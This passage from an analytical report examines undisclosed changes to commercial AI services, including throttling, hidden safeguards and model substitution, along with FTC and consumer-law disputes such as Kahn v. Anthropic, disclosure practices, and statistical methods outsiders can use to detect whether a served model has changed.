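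This is a serious objection to the FTC's political examples, especially since they all lean the same way politically. It is much weaker against an ordinary hidden change. If a company sells access to one model and secretly supplies a cheaper one, a regulator can prove the deception without judging anyone's opinions. The critics leave room for such a case, since Public Knowledge and its partners accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' marketing claims, and ICLE accepts that the agency may act against false advertising.

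Others object that "accurate" has no clear meaning here. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen describes asking three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All of them named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong. ZwillGen also argues that a model has no natural, neutral state for a developer to distort, because developers must make choices at every stage of training to produce a useful product.

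The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which worked well on white men and badly on many other people. Correcting this made them more accurate overall.

A hidden change can often be judged against the same product without the change. Anthropic planned to make some of Claude Fable 5's answers worse than they would otherwise have been, and we can see that without a theory of the ideal answer. Sayyed suggests limiting the FTC's theory to facts that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified. Whether the model named on the screen wrote the answer is also verifiable.

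The FTC's authority is also disputed. The agency argues that Section 5 overrides any state law that requires companies to deceive people, and it names Colorado's law on AI discrimination as a likely example. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replies that only Congress can displace those laws, not an agency policy statement. Sayyed points out that there may be no conflict, because a company could follow the state law and tell its users so. This part of the proposal matters a great deal to Colorado but has little bearing on whether a hidden downgrade is deceptive.

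The evidence behind the proposal is also thin. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, another law firm's commentary, notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns a company that allegedly exaggerated what its AI tool could do. Sayyed argues that slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are vague boasts that the law normally ignores. If an implied promise isn't obvious from the advertising itself, the FTC would need evidence of what consumers understood, perhaps from surveys. The figure on unchecked answers suggests that people rely on AI, but not that they have any particular belief about how companies train it.

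ICLE adds that the providers' terms warn users about errors. Anthropic, for example, tells consumers that outputs may contain "material inaccuracies". Such warnings are relevant if the FTC claims that companies promised perfect accuracy. They don't help much with a deliberate change, because a warning about errors doesn't tell users that the provider will secretly give some of them worse outputs.

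### Reducing a model's thinking to save computing power

Anthropic has denied throttling Claude Code, or making it think less at busy times, but the suspicion led to a narrower debate. In ICLE's *Turning Down the Thinking*, three of the center's section leads describe how they read the same log analysis and reached three different conclusions. They call the apparent decline at peak hours circumstantial but suggestive evidence of throttling, which is generous because the logs gave this pattern little support.

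A provider that throttles can defend the practice as a sensible way to share scarce computers. If its machines can handle 100,000 requests an hour without throttling and 120,000 arrive, it can turn some users away, make everyone wait, or cut the computing power for each answer by a sixth. Many subscribers on a flat monthly fee might well prefer the last option.

Someone who accepts all this can still object to secrecy. Subscribers who know that answers are weaker in the afternoon can save their hardest work for the evening or try a competitor. Otherwise, they may waste hours rewriting a good question. On this view, the problem is missing information, and a notice would solve most of it.

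Another approach is to ask what the company sold. If it advertised high effort at all hours, throttling breaks that promise, even if it is efficient. If it sold only access to a chatbot, a subscriber may have paid for whatever quality the company could manage at the time. The price alone doesn't show which it sold, because a company could charge a flat fee for either.

The FTC's proposal could support a provider that reduces effort because it is short of computers. In the proposal, the FTC interprets AI companies as promising the best output possible "given technological and resource constraints", and a shortage of computers is a resource constraint. A company that cut effort to raise profits while it had computers to spare would find it harder to rely on those words. AT&T also defended its slowdowns as a way to manage a crowded network, and its settlement leaves open how far that defense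 can go.

### Kahn v. Anthropic and the FTC's subpoenas

Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued Anthropic in June 2026 on behalf of a proposed class over whether subscribers could use Claude as much as the company had advertised. The suit does not concern how well Claude answered. Anthropic sold two versions of its Max plan, for $100 and $200 a month, with the words "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Pro is its cheaper plan, at about $20.

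In *Class Action Complaint*, Kahn (2026) relies largely on Anthropic's own emails. In July 2025 the company told most Pro subscribers to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with its Sonnet 4 model, most subscribers to the $100 plan to expect 140 to 280, and most subscribers to the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480. The figures for the two larger plans are 3.5 and 6 times the Pro figures, rather than 5 and 20 times. By these figures, the $200 plan cost more per hour than the $100 plan, although the sign-up page advertised a 50% saving. According to Kahn, each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so nobody could compare the plans from one message.

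In a notice below the plans, Anthropic warned customers that usage limits applied and that prices and plans were "subject to change at Anthropic's discretion". Customers also ticked a box accepting the terms. Kahn argues that the notice did not explain how Anthropic measured usage, and that the help pages about limits were not part of the sign-up process.

Anthropic argued that the subscribers were ignoring the actual wording of its promises, and it called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Both sides could be partly right. A subscriber quoted in the complaint thought that the $200 plan lengthened each five-hour session but barely changed the weekly limit. If so, a multiplier could be accurate for the session and badly wrong for the week.

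On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted in part and denied in part Anthropic's motion to dismiss, according to the docket entry for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*. The judge called the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that the key claims survived but others did not.

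This is a modest victory for Kahn. At this stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a valid claim. Nobody has yet proved that Anthropic misled anyone. It is also easier to argue about "20x" than about the quality of an answer, because both sides can count hours. And consumers can't sue under Section 5, so private cases like this one depend on other consumer laws, many of which also ask what a reasonable consumer would believe. But the case is going ahead, although the sign-up page warned that plans could change.

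CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The request about safeguards could in principle turn up hidden safeguards, but a subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of deceiving users about any hidden safeguards.

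### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 fits the test for deception fairly well, at least for customers who read only the launch post, which suggested that every restriction would be visible. The model's name would have remained accurate, but "made by Fable 5" could mislead the way "made from five ounces of milk" could, because customers would assume they were getting the usual benefit.

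The system card is Anthropic's best defense because the FTC considers a practice from the perspective of the group it affects, and the researchers whom Anthropic's safeguards targeted do read system cards. Sears, by contrast, put its disclosure in a document that hardly anyone had reason to read closely. Still, an Anthropic customer could subscribe without ever seeing the card. No court appears to have decided whether a system card can correct a misleading impression that a company creates elsewhere.

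Materiality would be the easiest element to prove. An engineer deciding whether to use Fable 5 for training code would want to know that Anthropic might secretly make the code worse, and researchers' reaction is good evidence of this.

The question is harder when the customer had read the card. That customer was not deceived about the policy when subscribing, but could still be misled later by an answer that looked like the model's best effort. To treat this as a second deception, a court would have to count the answer as a representation by Anthropic, or the lack of notice about how Anthropic had altered it as an omission. American courts do not seem to have settled this. If they rejected both theories, a sufficiently prominent warning at sign-up would protect the provider under Section 5, even if users never learned which answers it had weakened.

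The FTC's 2026 proposal would strengthen the case against the original plan. ZwillGen quotes it on intentionally producing "a worse output in service of another objective", which is close to what Anthropic intended. But the proposal focuses on ideological aims, and the FTC exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Anthropic could argue that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading is a similar purpose. However, the exemption doesn't obviously extend to limits on requests about pretraining or chip design, and the FTC hasn't explained exactly what it covers.

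Sayyed calls these exemptions arbitrary, because an undisclosed safety refusal can frustrate a user's request just as much as an undisclosed political goal. It seems better to draw the line by whether the user can see what happened than by the company's purpose. A model that hands over deliberately weakened code leaves the user believing they received its best work, which a plain refusal doesn't do.

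An enforcer might reasonably decline to act, since Anthropic abandoned the plan within days and apologized. But the quick reversal doesn't show that the plan was lawful.

### Claude Code

Anthropic is in a much stronger position on the lower default for reasoning effort in Claude Code, because its dialog box appeared where affected users were most likely to see it. Some users missed the message, as some would with any method of notice, but the test is what a reasonable consumer would understand.

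Anthropic gave no comparable notice of the line that shortened Claude Code's answers. A case against Anthropic would be weakest on materiality, because the measured loss was small and lasted only four days. A larger or longer loss might well be material. No court has decided how much worse an AI service must become before silence about it counts as a material omission.

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning is closer to the ordinary errors that the FTC excludes from its proposal. A company in this position would face more legal risk once it understood the fault, particularly if it kept selling subscriptions for weeks without mentioning it.

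Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models could cause the company more trouble than any of the three changes. The FTC usually presumes that express claims like this one are material. Its truth depends on whether "models" means the weights or the product that subscribers use. If the FTC challenged the statement, a survey of Claude Code users would probably be better evidence than a technical definition.

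## What meaningful disclosure of AI behavior would require

Anthropic's dialog box about the lower default effort in Claude Code was more useful than anything in its terms. It appeared after the change took effect, explained the change, and gave people a way to opt out. A disclosure is meaningful if it lets the people affected by a change notice it, understand what it does to their task, and act on it.

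To notice a change, users need to know what changed, whom it applies to and when it started. To understand it, they need to know roughly how large the effect is. To act, they need to know their options, and which option makes sense often depends on why the provider made the change. An engineer whose answers got worse because a classifier mistook routine work for hacking should appeal, while someone whose answers got worse because of crowded servers should try again in the evening.

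All this can fit in about 40 words: "From March 4, Claude Code uses medium reasoning effort by default, to shorten waits. This applies to everyone who has not chosen a level. In our coding tests it solved 2% fewer problems. You can return to high effort in the menu." The 2% figure is invented, but a company that tests a change before releasing it should have a real one.

Providers already have tools that can supply each of these facts:

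| What the user needs to know | What can supply it |
|---|---|
| What changed | A change log or a published system prompt |
| For whom | A log entry that names the plan, app or type of request, or a notice at the time |
| From when | A fixed version name or a dated log entry |
| Why | A log entry or a reason attached to a refusal |
| How large the effect is | Test results from before and after the change |
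| What they can do | A notice that offers a setting, another model or an appeal |

### Fixed versions and change logs

A fixed version is a model name that always points to the same snapshot. Developers can test software against it and expect the same model until they choose a new name. Anthropic promises this for models from its 4.6 generation onward, stating that it does not update the "weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Some of its older short names instead point to the most recent snapshot. The two kinds of name look alike, so developers have to check the documentation to know which they are using.

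Fixed versions are better than notices because they let the customer decide when a change happens. But they fix only what the provider counts as part of the version. In June 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguards with visible ones without changing the model's name. The same model name can also give different customers different models. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* warns that this can happen with the company's specialist cybersecurity models, depending on what access OpenAI has approved.

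Fixed versions are also retired eventually. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that on November 23, 2026, the company told developers it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 as a replacement. Developers had 60 days to test the new model on their own work.

Change logs are useful to more people, because most chatbot subscribers can't choose a snapshot. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) is a good example of a short entry. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on other companies' models. In the June 5 entry, GitHub announced that it had removed two OpenAI models from most of Copilot that day. It named a replacement for each, explained that one of the old models was still available for code review, and told administrators they might have to switch the replacements on.

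A team reading this entry would know what to do next, but couldn't tell from the replacement's name whether it would make their work better or worse. Anyone who first learned of the removal from the entry had no time to prepare.

A log is much more valuable if it is complete. If a provider lists every deliberate change on the day it happens, a subscriber who gets a run of bad answers can check the log, find nothing, and reasonably start by looking for a problem in their own questions. But if the provider sometimes adds entries weeks late, as OpenAI did with its January cut in thinking time, the subscriber learns nothing from finding no entry.

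### Published prompts and test results

A provider can also publish its system prompts, so anyone can compare the old and new text. Anthropic has done this for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

These prompts can have serious effects. In the revised Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) reports that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that the company largely dealt with this by editing the prompt on its website. A company that builds its own counseling app on the API doesn't get that prompt, so it would need to know about the weakness and write its own instructions.

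But reading a prompt is a poor way to predict its effect. Even Anthropic misjudged the effect of the 100-word limit in Claude Code until it ran a broader set of tests.

Developers should measure the size of an effect by running the same tasks before and after a change. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 programming problems at high effort and 780 at medium effort. An engineer who gives it 50 similar problems a week can expect about one more failure each week at medium effort, and can decide whether faster answers are worth the extra failure.

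The average can still mislead people whose work is unusual. If the model used to solve 50 of the 100 hardest problems, and all 20 extra failures came from that group, an engineer who brings it only hard problems would see the failure rate rise from 50% to 70%. A useful result therefore includes a breakdown by type of task and a description of the tests, since the provider chooses them.

Even a rough comparison with other models can show a security engineer what kind of help to expect. In the revised card, Anthropic explains that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on subjects where the classifiers trigger, and about as well as Mythos 5, the version without the new safeguards, on subjects where they do not.

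### How the revised Fable 5 notice works

Change logs and test results give everyone the same description of a change. If a provider restricts only some requests, it needs to notify the affected user when the restriction is applied. After June 11, Anthropic designed such a notice for each way of accessing Fable 5.

Users of Claude's apps see which model answered. Developers on the main API get a reason when a request is refused, and can then use their own code to try another model. They can also choose in advance to have Anthropic switch models for them, in which case the response records the switch. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch is automatic and the customer can't turn it off, but Anthropic records an event each time.

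On the API, a refusal includes a category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to make their software depend on it, because the wording may change. Software can use the category instead, which according to Anthropic identifies the classifier that blocked the request. The model also sometimes declines a request itself, without any classifier.

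A machine-readable reason for each refusal helps customers who send more requests than anyone could read. A company that sends 50,000 a day can count its refusals by category, notice that "cyber" refusals tripled on Tuesday, and send those requests to a different model while it investigates.

Disclosure also helps people who test models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains a testing program called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each answer. Without that record, a tester could count Opus 4.8's failures as Fable 5's. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics of the original safeguards worried that academics could not benchmark the model, and the new design largely removes that problem.

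The API notice may not reach the person the restriction affects, because it goes to the developer. Suppose a tutoring company advertises lessons with Fable 5 and turns on automatic fallback. A student asks about cell biology, a classifier flags the question, and Opus 4.8 answers. Anthropic has told the tutoring company, but the student won't be told about the switch unless the company displays the notice. A provider could fix this by requiring developers to pass such notices on to their users.

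### OpenAI's cyber_policy error

OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity on its API usually restricts an account instead of a single request. If its systems detect enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the model, and the developer's software receives an error with the code "cyber_policy".

Who loses access depends partly on the developer. OpenAI lets developers attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users. If they do, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after warnings and a review by a person. If they don't, it may cut off the whole organization. For example, if one student attempts a break-in at a coding school that never set up identifiers, all 2,000 students could lose access. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data can also get the error on single requests, even partway through an answer.

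The error code shows a developer that access has stopped for cybersecurity reasons. The restriction ends after seven days, and OpenAI explains how to appeal it sooner. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, so someone who crossed one by accident may not know which requests to avoid. But a developer who gets an error won't mistake it for the model's best answer and can switch to another model the same day. This makes the error a much better disclosure than OpenAI's silent rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests in February.

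OpenAI has since adopted a gentler approach for users of Codex, its coding tool. When a request needs a further safety check, the user sees a message that the check may take extra time, and can either wait or retry on a faster but less capable model. OpenAI adds that the message doesn't mean it has found a violation, and that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". That promise covers only this control, but the design is good because it lets the user decide whether to switch to a weaker model.

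If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check everything the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The notice is less clear about this. The help page explains it, but a user who gets a slow answer to a recipe question might not think to look there.

### Why 0.03% of traffic does not settle who should know

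A company might accept these requirements for large changes but argue that some changes are too small to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the original Fable 5 safeguards would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic also expected the effect to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so the share of total traffic may understate the effect on those organizations.

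Suppose that all of the affected traffic came from exactly 0.1% of organizations. The share of their requests that the safeguards touched would be:

affected share = (affected traffic as a share of all traffic) ÷ (these organizations' share of all traffic)

If the organizations were of average size, they would send 0.1% of all traffic. The safeguards affect an estimated 0.03% of all traffic, so they would weaken 30% of the answers these organizations got. If the organizations were ten times the average size, the share would fall to 3%, and at a hundred times it would be 0.3%. The smallest size that fits the estimate is three tenths of the average, in which case the safeguards would weaken every answer these organizations got.

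The estimate is therefore consistent with anything from a rare nuisance to a product that never works properly. Even 3% could be serious for the people affected. If a laboratory sent 10,000 requests a day and the 300 affected by the safeguards all came from a small pretraining team that sent 400, that team would get weakened answers three quarters of the time.

A high percentage doesn't show that a change matters much to users either. When OpenAI reduced teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant, the change could have affected anyone's conversations, but few people would have acted differently if they had known. Fable 5's visible safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The figure for the hidden safeguards is a share of traffic, not sessions, but they were clearly far less common. Researchers still objected much more to the hidden safeguards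 because they could not see when one had affected their work.

A better way to judge a change is to look only at the affected people and ask how often it happens to them, how much worse it makes their results, and whether they could notice it without being told. The original Fable 5 safeguards did badly on the last point and possibly on all three.

The overall percentage of requests affected does matter for choosing how to tell people. Emailing every customer about the Fable 5 safeguards would have bothered 999 organizations for each one that had a reason to care. A notice attached to each affected answer would have reached only the people who needed it, and at a rate of 0.03%, it would have appeared about 300 times in a million requests. The low percentage was therefore a good reason to notify people when their answers were affected.

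### Too many notices

Frequent notices are a harder problem, and the average rate is again misleading. If fallback occurs in 5% of sessions, someone who starts four sessions each working day will see about one notice a week, which seems tolerable, but a biologist might see several an hour and soon stop reading them.

Evidence from web browsers suggests that people read warnings when they have reason to take them seriously. In "Alice in Warningland" (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. One plausible explanation is that certificate warnings were often false alarms. Users could similarly learn to ignore a provider's notices if its classifier were inaccurate, and the best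 remedy would be a more accurate classifier.

Short labels also seem to help, at least for people who are already looking for something. In "Standardizing Privacy Notices" (2010), Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave 764 people privacy policies in different formats, including ordinary full text and a standardized table modeled on food nutrition labels. People with a standardized version found information more accurately and quickly, and they disliked the task less.

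Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton got a much less encouraging result in "Simplification of Privacy Disclosures" (2016). Before asking people about their sex lives, they presented a privacy notice that described unusually intrusive uses of the answers. Some participants got a version simplified according to recommended practice, and others got a warning label. Neither made much difference to what people understood or how much they revealed.

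The two results are compatible because Kelley and colleagues told people to find specific facts, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton let them ignore the notice and go on to something else. A subscriber who suspects that a model has changed is like Kelley's participants and would benefit from a clear, standardized change log. A subscriber signing up is more like Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants, so a simpler summary of the terms would probably achieve little.

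Neither experiment involved AI or tested a notice attached to a particular answer. A provider could easily test whether its own users notice such a message and what they do next.

Providers also make many small changes to snapshots, prompts and settings, and these don't all need the same kind of notice. A change in tone can go in the log. If tests show a loss of quality, people who use the affected setting should get a message in the product before the change. When a provider substitutes a model or restricts a particular request, the notice should appear with the answer.

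When a model's tone changes, users may mostly need advice on adapting. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to review conversations the user enjoyed and write instructions for itself based on them. This helps when someone misses an old model's style, but it can't restore an ability the new model lacks.

Companies often give different users different versions of an AI system to see which they prefer, and telling each person which version they have could bias the results. A company could still announce that a test is under way, let people leave it, and publish the outcome. Without an announcement, people may suspect tests that never happened. A developer in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* believed OpenAI was testing different coding models on users and concluded that "your choice is not really your choice".

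### Describing a limit without giving it away

Companies have two good reasons not to disclose everything. Competitors could copy a technique that makes a model cheaper to run, and policy violators could learn how to avoid a safeguard. Both reasons apply mainly to how a change works, whereas users mostly need to know its effects. For example, a provider that halves the computing power needed to serve a model can keep the method secret and still disclose that answers about long documents got slightly worse.

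Companies may also overestimate how much disclosure endangers security. Eight of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

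If a full description would weaken a safeguard, a provider can announce that the safeguard exists without revealing what triggers it. This works well when the provider also tells users that the safeguard has been triggered. For example, OpenAI keeps its cybersecurity thresholds secret, but the developer knows when access has stopped. Without that notice, a general announcement works badly, as researchers' doubts about the original Fable 5 safeguards showed.

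Visible refusals give violators something to probe, as Anthropic argued, but naming the subject of a refusal adds little to what they learn from the refusal itself. Someone whose request for attack code is refused can already guess that the category is cybersecurity. An innocent user benefits much more, because the label "cyber" explains why a question about testing their own login page was refused.

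A company could also tell people later. The US Wiretap Act takes this approach because warning suspects first would defeat the purpose of a wiretap. A judge must generally have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days of its end, but can postpone this for good reason. An AI company that secretly restricted an account during an investigation could similarly tell the user afterwards which answers it had altered.

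Delayed notice is useful only while the harm can still be undone. A researcher who learns after a month that some code was deliberately weakened can rerun an analysis before publishing it, but the notice comes too late for someone who shipped a product with the code that same afternoon. Delay is therefore easier to defend for a specific investigation than for an automatic filter that affects many innocent people.

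A company could also disclose the details only to an independent auditor. The auditor might examine 500 requests that a hidden safeguard had flagged, find that 340 were harmless, and make the company fix its classifier. This would partly answer the objection that the company judges its own conduct, and it could reveal errors that users can't see. But the people who sent those 340 requests would still have relied on weakened answers. Auditing can supplement notice to users, and might be enough for details that no user needs, such as the exact threshold of a classifier. An audit helps someone whose answer was secretly made worse only if the company must also tell that person what happened.

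### What the law requires when a model changes

Recent AI laws require a good deal of documentation, mostly about how dangerous a model is and how its developer built it. They are much less useful to users who want to know why their chatbot got worse.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, provide information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Penalties apply from August 2, 2026. Most of the large American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. They agree to update their documentation when relevant details change, including for new versions of a model, and to keep old documentation for ten years. A company building on the model can ask for further information and should receive it within 14 days.

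This could help the coding school or the tutoring company, but the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public transparency from these developers. Article 19 of the digital content directive is still far more useful to a European subscriber facing a hidden change.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include any general restrictions on uses of the model. Retraining a model to give it major new abilities would probably count as a substantial modification, but lowering its default effort almost certainly would not. The rule on restrictions seems to concern what users may do, so it might not cover a developer's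 plan to weaken some answers.

The California law lets a developer leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify what it left out as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible, and providers could adopt it for change logs, with an entry such as "We changed a biology safeguard on May 3 and are withholding details for security reasons."

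New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it mainly covers severe dangers, so it is unlikely to apply to a cut in a model's thinking time.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the FTC write disclosure rules for the largest developers, including any with more than 10 million monthly users. These developers would have to disclose each model's version and release date and an "overview of past edits to such model". The FTC would host similar information on its website in a machine-readable format, but developers would give some sensitive material only to the agency. A company that built on another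 developer's model would also have to disclose any significant change it made.

The bill's main problem is that "edits to such model" might cover only new weights. A provider could argue that changing a prompt, a routing rule or the default effort is not an edit to the model. The FTC could settle this in its rules by defining an edit according to its effect on answers.

The FTC would also have to let companies comply by including the information in a larger document, such as a system card. A log of edits could then be hard to find in a long PDF, although the bill also calls for a consumer-friendly format. However, the bill's security exceptions are fairly narrow. Companies would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction, and the listed grounds do not include trade secrets as such.

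Two House Democrats and one House Republican introduced the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) explains that AI companies want a single federal standard instead of separate rules in states such as California, New York and Colorado. Whether a federal law would help users would depend largely on whether it added to the state rules or replaced them with weaker ones.

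### What companies publish without being forced to

The Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for lowest at 14.

Changes to the index account for part of the fall in the average score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did poorly. But some companies also stopped publishing information that they had previously disclosed.

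All 13 companies publish a change log for their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, don't publish a protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that without one, developers can find it hard to be sure which version they are using. Another question is whether a company discloses the quantization of the model it serves. Quantization means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory and computing power. It can slightly change the model's answers, so a provider could use it to make a hidden change.

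Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Consumers have less power to make such demands, so they may get less information.

The Index gives companies a point for disclosing a change log, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the log is complete. OpenAI received that point in December 2025, a month before it cut thinking time, a change it was slow to record.

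## How outsiders can check whether behavior changed

A provider that promises to log every change can still leave one out, and it faces little consequence if customers can't detect the omission. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell from a model's answers whether the model has changed.

Outsiders can't tell from one bad answer whether a model's behavior has changed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a model completes 80% of the tasks people give it, it will fail three in a row 0.8% of the time. If 10,000 subscribers each give it three tasks today, about 80 of them will see only failures, and some will suspect a hidden change that never happened.

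### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. In one, the researchers asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version skipped the reasoning.

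These figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that the model's behavior had changed but its ability hadn't.

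In the revised study, half the numbers were not prime, and the March version still did well. The likely reason is that Chen and colleagues drew the non-primes at random. More than half of them were probably even, and a model can reject an even number such as 16,450 with hardly any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. GPT-4's apparent decline therefore depended heavily on which numbers the testers picked.

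Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test. The June GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, and the researchers counted such answers as failures because a computer could not run them directly. They did not check whether the code was correct, so a change in formatting looked like lost ability. The change would still have broken the product of a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of change is a real problem for users. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

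Both versions of GPT-4 were still available under separate names, so the researchers could test them side by side. After a hidden change, the old version is usually gone, so an outsider can compare the new version's answers only with answers collected earlier.

### How many tasks a benchmark needs

The simplest method is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, at regular intervals and watch the score. How many tasks this takes depends on how large a fall the tester wants to detect. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of catching a real fall (80% power). With those settings, the number of tasks needed before the change, and again after it, is roughly:

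n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the tester needs about 290 tasks before and 290 after. If the change affects only three tasks in ten, overall success falls by three points, to 77%, and the tester needs about 2,900 each time. That is ten times as many tasks for a fall about a third as large, because the difference is squared. Using the same tasks both times can reduce these numbers somewhat, since differences in difficulty then matter less.

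Someone who runs such a test every day should also expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold reduces them but requires more tasks, which soon becomes expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Benchmarks are also poor at detecting subtle changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a quantized version of a large Llama 3 model, which scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 78.2% for the full model. They also warn that a dishonest provider could recognize published benchmark questions and use the full model only for those.

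Private tasks are harder to recognize, and they show whether the customer's own work is getting worse, which matters most to the customer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies keep a set of these tasks as tests and block any model update that fails them. This works well if the customer decides when to update. If the provider changes the model silently, the tests can only detect problems after the change.

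### Comparing two sets of answers

Another approach is to ask whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model, without grading them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in five steps:

1. Choose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each from a trusted copy of the model, and ten from the service under test.
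3. Compare pairs of continuations position by position and count how often they match.
4. Add the average match within the trusted set to the average match within the tested set, then subtract twice the average match between the two sets.
5. Shuffle the two sets together many times and repeat the calculation, to learn how large a gap chance alone produces.

If continuations match at an average of 20 positions within each set and 15 positions between sets, the gap is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. The gap should be close to zero if both sets came from the same model.

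Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. They could also detect when a model had a little extra training on computer code, even though they only asked it to continue Wikipedia extracts. This means a test on one subject can reveal retraining on another.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his tie to the company, and the code is public, so anyone can rerun the test.

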